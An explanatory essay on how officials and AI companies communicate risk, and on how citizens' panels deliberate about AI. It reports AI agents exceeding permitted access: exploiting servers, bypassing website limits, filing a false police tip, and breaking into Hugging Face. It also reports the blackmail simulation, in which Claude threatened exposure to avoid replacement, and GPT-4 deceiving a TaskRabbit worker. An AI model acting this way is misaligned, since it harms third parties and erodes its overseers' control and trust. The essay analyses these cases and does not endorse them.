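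The British public inquiry into BSE (mad cow disease), led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It concluded that the government had not lied about the risk to humans, because ministers and officials sincerely believed it was remote. They had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed when the truth came out and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

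The inquiry also examined how the message changed as officials repeated it. For years they cited Southwood's report as if it had shown scientifically that the danger was remote, and left out its warning about the consequences if it was wrong. The claim that beef was safe also depended on abattoirs removing the banned parts, but many statements did not mention this, so people took them to mean that BSE could not infect humans. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to some carcasses passed as fit to eat. Abattoir workers who had heard for years that there was no danger probably saw less reason to be careful.

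The 178 deaths amount to about one in every 330,000 people in the country, so "remote" was a fair description of the individual risk. But Dorrell had ruled the risk out entirely, and ten cases disproved that. In 1996 nobody knew whether the deaths would eventually number in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands.

BSE is a famous case because the reassurance failed, so it is better evidence of how much harm a false assurance can do than of how often reassurance fails. Officials have given thousands of assurances about food, medicines and chemicals that turned out to be correct and led to no inquiry. Even the BSE assurances may have worked at first, since beef sales dropped in 1990 and then recovered.

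### L'Aquila

Reassurance can also do direct harm by persuading people to drop a sensible habit. In early 2009 the Italian city of L'Aquila had months of small tremors, and a local technician alarmed residents by predicting a large earthquake. On March 31 the government sent scientists to a meeting in the city. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the national civil protection department, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, a claim seismologists do not accept. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine.

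Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some of the dead would normally have gone outdoors after a tremor, as local families had done for generations, but had stayed inside because of what officials said. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and shortened De Bernardinis's sentence.

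Italy's case against the scientists was about false reassurance, though many people abroad believed they had been prosecuted for failing to predict an earthquake. On March 31, officials could have said that a large earthquake was still unlikely but that the tremors made one slightly more likely than usual, and told people to keep to their normal precautions. This would have been accurate and probably would not have caused a panic.

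### "Minimal" and "unacceptable"

AI companies now face a similar choice of words when their models do something unintended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, described Claude exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed earlier that year.

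News reports used stronger terms. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, wrote on the technology site Engadget that the agents had "meddled" with the sites. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, also reported that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations as a precaution. By the logic of the phone experiments, this could have worried readers, since a company would hardly take such a step over something trivial.

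The strongest reaction came from the Philadelphia police, whose website had received Claude's false tip about an unsolved murder. In a statement quoted in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026), the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic found out on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent the tip. It told the police nine days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). For anyone concerned about control, the slow detection is more worrying than the slow reporting, because Anthropic couldn't report the tip until it had noticed it.

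The police and Anthropic largely agreed about the damage. The police said that their own safeguards had limited the impact, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present invented information as if it came from a person who knew about a homicide. Anthropic was describing how much harm the incident caused, while the police were describing what it revealed about the company's control of its models, which is closer to signal value. Even an accurate reassurance about harm does not address that complaint.

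Anthropic had already revised one of its accounts. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reported that this quick search had missed some transcripts. Staff noticed this while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, which led them to a fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

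Anthropic's correction could be an argument for or against early disclosure. The company published an incomplete count and had to correct it six weeks later, which a suspicious reader could take as evidence of carelessness or concealment. But British officials repeated Southwood's provisional judgment for seven years, and six weeks is quick by comparison. The error came to light because an outside organisation was going to look at the records.

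### Who believes a company

A reassurance can only work if people think the speaker would have said something different had the news been bad. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none, including 45% who had none.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an incident was minor, and expects the company to call a minor incident minor 95% of the time. If the company then calls this incident minor, how much that should reassure the reader depends on how often they think the company would say the same about a serious one.

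| Chance that the company would call a serious incident minor | Reader's new estimate that the incident was minor |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 95% | 50% |

A reader with no trust in a company learns nothing from its reassurance about an incident, but will probably believe its admission that the incident happened, because companies seldom invent embarrassing facts about themselves. Disclosure by a distrusted company may therefore alarm people even when everything in it is true, since they accept the bad news and ignore the reassurance.

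The police statement might have been more reassuring about the damage than Anthropic's. The police had good reason to complain, yet they said that no investigator had received the tip. This suggests that AI companies should let the people affected, or independent investigators, describe how serious an incident was. In its October report, Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but readers have only Anthropic's account to rely on.

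The poll is a limited guide to how people receive a particular statement, because it asked about the leaders of AI companies in general. Someone who distrusts those leaders' motives may still believe a detailed account from the companies' engineers. Quinnipiac also published the poll nine days before the October disclosure, so it can't show whether that disclosure raised or lowered trust.

### Whether to disclose

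The case against disclosure is that it frightens people about events that did little harm and punishes honest companies. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and reports what it finds will look worse than a rival that doesn't search. Disclosing precautions has the same drawback. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported a temporary pause in some training and testing, which also showed readers that something had gone wrong. If the public responds to each admission with more anger, companies have a reason to search less carefully.

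This argument is weakest on how large the alarm would be. In the phone experiments, official precautions raised one measure of concern by about a third of a point out of seven, and often did not raise it at all. An escaped AI agent is more dramatic than advice to use a headset, so the effect could be larger. However, the experiments on near misses suggest that disclosure could instead make people less cautious. Nobody appears to have tested how disclosures by AI companies affect the public, so it would be wrong to assume that they cause panic.

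Incidents are also hard to keep secret. The Philadelphia police already had the tip in their records, and Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it. If an outsider reveals an incident first, the public learns about both the incident and the attempt to keep it quiet. Because people lose trust more easily than they regain it, a company would need many uneventful disclosures to make up for one exposed secret.

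Calling an incident minor carries a smaller version of the same risk. If a company describes ten incidents as minor, and each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will turn out to be wrong. A company can reduce this risk by publishing what it knows, what it hasn't yet checked and what would change its assessment. The Phillips Inquiry similarly recommended that officials admit uncertainty and trust the public to respond rationally to openness.

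The evidence favours openness, though less firmly than its advocates suggest. BSE and L'Aquila show the harm that false reassurance can do, but people remember these two disasters because the reassurance was false. In the experiments, precautions caused little alarm, but the subject was one that most people rarely think about. Neither kind of evidence covers a public that already distrusts AI companies and has heard some of their staff say that AI could kill everyone.

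It also matters whether the hazard is as small as the message says. Health agencies could reasonably want people to worry less about phone masts, because decades of research had found no consistent evidence of harm within exposure limits. AI researchers have no similar agreement that the risk of catastrophe is small. Successful reassurance might therefore do more damage than a failed attempt, as it did in L'Aquila to the families who stayed indoors.

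## What this means for public deliberation about advanced AI

To weigh a company's reassurance against an expert's warning, people need to know roughly how AI systems usually behave. Most know only a few unusual examples, because editors choose stories that stand out, so a debate about advanced AI that relies on the news starts from a biased sample.

### The sampling problem

Suppose an AI system gets 800 of every 1,000 tasks right. Organisers show ten of its errors to one citizens' panel (a group of ordinary people who study a question and make recommendations) and ten of its successes to another. All 20 examples are genuine. The table shows what each panel should conclude if its members start with no idea how often the system fails and assume the examples are typical.

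| What the panel sees | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Ten errors | 92% |
| Ten feats | 8% |
| Five of each | 50% |
| Eight feats and two errors | 25% |

The true rate is 20%, so both panels are wrong about the same system. Five examples of each kind would look balanced but still mislead people. Discussion within a panel would not help either, because every member has seen the same examples.

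Choosing examples at random is better, but ten are too few. If a system makes errors 20% of the time, a random ten would include no errors about one time in nine. With 100 examples, the share of errors would fall between 12% and 28% about 95% of the time.

Even 100 random examples would probably miss the failures that matter most for catastrophic risk, because those are rare. In Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests, for example, roughly one in 47,000 transcripts involved unauthorised access, so a random sample of 100 would include such a case about once in 470 attempts. A panel therefore needs a random sample of ordinary results and, separately, a full list of the known serious incidents.

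### What a fair set of examples needs

When a panel hears about a serious incident, it should also learn how often such incidents happen. The rate depends on what is counted. Anthropic's later and much wider search found about one serious case in 120 million transcripts, a rate some 2,500 times lower than in cybersecurity tests, probably because those tests push a model to break into things. The panel should see both rates, since a critic would quote the higher one and a company the lower. It should also know how much people use the system. At one case in 120 million, a system that handled a billion tasks a day would produce about eight cases a day.

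Panel members also need to know how old the system was. A briefing written in September 2026 could have correctly reported that Claude had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but it would have been badly out of date by late November.

A single result can't show whether performance is improving or declining, so a panel should see results from the same test at several dates. No single result would show the sharp rise in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test during 2026, for example. Trends can also move in opposite directions. If serious failures became ten times rarer per task while the number of tasks grew a hundredfold, incidents would increase tenfold even though the system had become more reliable.

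The main practical difficulty is that AI companies hold most of the records. Even Anthropic's first search missed a serious incident. A panel that relied on companies to choose its examples would also have a sampling problem.

### Stanford's deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes how organisers poll a random, representative sample of people and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the poll again. Average opinions often change substantially, and political opponents can move closer together on complicated policy questions, though not on ones mainly about identity.

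Over a weekend in October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a large early public deliberation on AI, bringing together 1,545 people in four countries online. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that participants considered 38 proposals about chatbots, each with arguments for and against. The proposals covered questions such as how human a chatbot should seem and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with one. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys without taking part in the discussions.

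| Country | AI has a positive impact, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Before the event, the statement Americans agreed with most was that chatbots may misinterpret questions or give incorrect answers. Afterwards, it was that chatbots save companies time by automating tasks. But agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 points, so people can learn about a technology's faults and still come to like it more.

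The discussions may not have caused all of the change in opinion. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, so some may have come to view AI more favorably because they tried it. Fewer than one in ten of the people interviewed at the start took part. Weighting the results can correct for differences in age and education, but not for the traits that make someone willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

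Later forums also dealt with everyday uses of AI:

- Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey who discussed how far AI agents should act on their own initiative.
- In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about work, housing and health care, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.
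- In June 2026 Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported on 319 Americans who discussed AI devices that people wear.

The forum most relevant to control failures took place in November 2025, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that they also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

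Approval is a safeguard only if the agent stops to ask for it. The Hugging Face attack came eight months later, so asking the same question of a new group that had heard about the attack would show whether people still find approval reassuring.

None of these forums took catastrophic risk as its subject, so they can't show whether deliberation raises or lowers fear of it. The Harvard event did address extinction, and belief in it rose, but the main speaker was there to argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In both settings, participants' views moved towards the material they were given. If the organisers choose unrepresentative material, careful discussion may only spread a mistaken view.

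### Citizens' panels in Europe

In Britain, Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) described workshops on Magic Notes, a tool that writes up social workers' meetings. Only 13% of participants were satisfied with how social care worked, but after discussion 74% thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks. These figures measure different things, so they do not show that anyone changed their mind about the tool.

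The British People's Panel on AI came closer to advanced AI. Its recommendations, listed by Connected by Data (2024), begin with a global governing body for AI and a British system of governance centred on citizens. People might want a global body because they fear a catastrophe, but they might also want one to deal with fraud or the power of large companies.

During its presidency of the European Union, Belgium's government chose 60 citizens by lot for a panel on AI. They met from February to April 2024 and heard from about 20 experts in fields such as defence, employment and health, according to The Brussels Times' *First of its kind*. The panel's report, published by Missions Publiques (2024), opens with a participant's poem that compares the arrival of AI to the invention of TNT and the splitting of the atom.

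However, the panel's requests did not suggest that its members wanted to stop AI. Press Club Brussels reported that members were surprised that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and that they wanted the EU to invest heavily in AI for scientific research. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues* said members had overcome their apprehensions about AI. The panel produced a written report instead of before-and-after polls, so nobody can say how far its members' views on severe risk moved.

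In a Norwegian deliberative poll on government use of AI, participants discussed refugee placement, a welfare-to-work programme and parole. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* reports that they supported AI more after learning about these uses.

Most people got no briefing when ChatGPT arrived, and some became less favourable to AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from early 2022 and summer 2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to make decisions rose from 18% to 26%. The surveys and the forums covered different questions, and the forums mostly dealt with uses that had obvious benefits, so comparing them does not show that information calms people and headlines alarm them. A briefing on catastrophic risk might alarm people.

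### Experience and information

One field experiment separated personal experience of AI from information about it. In February 2023, researchers asked American online workers whether they supported using algorithms instead of people for government decisions, such as where to send police patrols and who should get food stamps. They then offered them a choice between a job that paid $3 and a similar-sounding one that paid $1. Either an algorithm or a named member of staff decided who got the better-paid job, although both jobs involved the same work.

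Workers read eight expert comments and rated their tone. Some read mostly hopeful comments about AI, some mostly critical ones, and the rest read about fashion. Several days later, what looked like a different employer asked again for their views on government algorithms, and 1,502 people answered.

Having an algorithm as a boss did not change participants' views, even among those it had turned down for the better job. They had noticed the algorithm, though, since those it assigned were less satisfied and put in less effort. Reading comments did change opinions. Compared with people who had read about fashion, those who had read hopeful comments were 12 points more likely to support using AI to decide where to enforce building rules, and those who had read critical comments were 8 points less likely. Opinions on using AI in parole decisions, which had the least support at the start, hardly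 changed.

The hopeful comments persuaded even people who had started out sceptical, whereas Plous found that people fit new events to their existing views. Good news also had more effect than bad, the reverse of Slovic's asymmetry. This is probably because most workers opposed such algorithms from the start, so the critical comments added little to what they already believed.

These results suggest that the public can learn about AI from evidence, and that a single striking encounter may matter less than an account of how the technology performs in general. But when the experiment took place, only 15% of participants were familiar with ChatGPT, and Democrats and Republicans held similar views. People may be harder to persuade now that concern about extinction divides liberals from conservatives. Participants were also judging ordinary government algorithms, and their views of those may have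 little to do with how they would view a machine that escapes human control.

### What Americans already prefer

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 77% of Americans wanted to slow or stop the development of powerful AI, including 30% who would stop it until someone could evaluate its safety and 47% who would slow it down. Respondents supported independent safety standards by 86% to 9%, and 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI.

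Other polls show opinion leaning the same way, but the size of the majority varies. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll used different wording, and Democrats were more concerned than Republicans in those that reported results by party. In a September poll of voters, half said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

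Such polls give only broad indicators of how the public might judge particular proposals, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. The 86% who backed safety standards may have had very different standards in mind. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development but not the possibility that China would take the lead, which is President Trump's main argument against slowing down. A deliberative poll could present that argument and the replies to it, then measure how many people still wanted a slower pace.

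### Policy windows

Majorities this large don't ensure that Congress will act. The political scientist John Kingdon explained in the 1980s why governments act on an issue at some moments and ignore it at others. Officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood changes, largely independently of one another. A "policy window" opens when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and a favourable mood coincide. It usually closes quickly, as attention moves elsewhere or officials decide they have done enough.

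Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the "focusing events" that often open these windows. They are sudden and rare, they do harm or show that greater harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. Congress had argued over oil pollution bills for more than a decade when the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed a similar bill into law in August 1990. Birkland also found that an organised community of scientists and engineers had proposals to offer on earthquakes, but that hurricanes had no such community.

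The Hugging Face attack fits Birkland's description well. A bill to let the government shut down dangerous models appeared two days after OpenAI's admission, so its sponsors had probably been thinking about it beforehand. Campaigners also list having a response ready as one of the conditions for a useful warning shot. A proposal written in a hurry is more likely to address the details of the last incident than the underlying danger.

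A September proposal shows how quickly people can respond to such an opening. Eleven days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly should help set that pace. They compare AI companies and governments to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and will do so if they expect the others to leave. Similarly, companies and governments might prefer a shared slowdown but keep racing because each doubts that the others would hold back.

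On this account, each side must be able to check that its rivals are keeping their word. Amodei and Sam Altman have promised independent evaluators access to their companies' systems. Landemore and Tang reply that the companies hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. They want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

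An assembly could not force anyone to slow down, so a slowdown would depend on Washington and Beijing accepting its verdict. Landemore had championed citizens' assemblies for years before AI became the subject. This is normal in Kingdon's account, where specialists often have a solution first and wait for a suitable problem, but it is a reason to ask whether an assembly suits this problem in particular.

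Deliberation is also slow. The Belgian panel took three months, not counting preparation. Within nine months of Three Mile Island, supporters of nuclear power had regained almost half of their lost lead. An assembly convened after an AI incident could easily report after much of the shift in public opinion had faded. It would be better to hold one beforehand, so that when an incident happens, lawmakers already know what an informed group of citizens would support.

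### Staged demonstrations

Without waiting for an accident, researchers can show the public what an AI system might do by building an artificial situation and publishing what happens. Supporters argue that these demonstrations make an abstract danger concrete without putting anyone at risk. Critics argue that a contrived situation misleads people about what AI systems do in ordinary use, and that the public will trust real warnings less after learning how researchers arranged the situation.

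The best-known example is the blackmail simulation that Anthropic published in June 2025. Claude managed a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Models from other companies did much the same.

The following month, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute criticised the wider research on whether AI models scheme against people. They compared it to the 1970s experiments on teaching language to apes, in which researchers too readily saw human abilities in their animals. They thought the AI research relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked proper comparisons, and described models as if they had human motives.

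Anthropic had already said that its scenario was artificial, that it had deliberately left the model few good options, and that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. It argued that safety tests should find dangerous behaviour before it happens. It reported that Claude used blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This weakens the objection that the model was only playing along with an obvious test, though what a model writes is an imperfect guide to why it acts.

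Later events have helped Anthropic's side of the argument. Claude has worked around restrictions on real websites, and OpenAI's models have broken into a real company, Hugging Face. These cases support the general warning that agents may do harmful things to reach a goal, but not the 96% figure, because neither involved blackmail. Ball and other sceptics pointed out that the Hugging Face attack began in a test with some safeguards turned off, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

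The 96% figure is easy to misread because the researchers chose the situation. If a model misbehaves in 1% of the scenarios that researchers might invent, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one such scenario by trying 200. Someone who sees only that scenario has the same problem as the panel that saw only ten errors. Researchers should therefore say how many scenarios they tried and which choices they took away from the model.

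Details about how an AI demonstration was run often disappear as the story spreads. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later showed that human testers had given the model more hints and help than most accounts mentioned. GPT-4 did lie, but people who had pictured it planning the whole scheme by itself had reason to feel misled.

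People who watch a crash test don't conclude that most car journeys end in a crash, because they know how often real crashes happen. No such rate exists for blackmail by AI, so a citizens' panel that watches the blackmail simulation should also see how the same model behaves when it has a harmless way to reach its goal.
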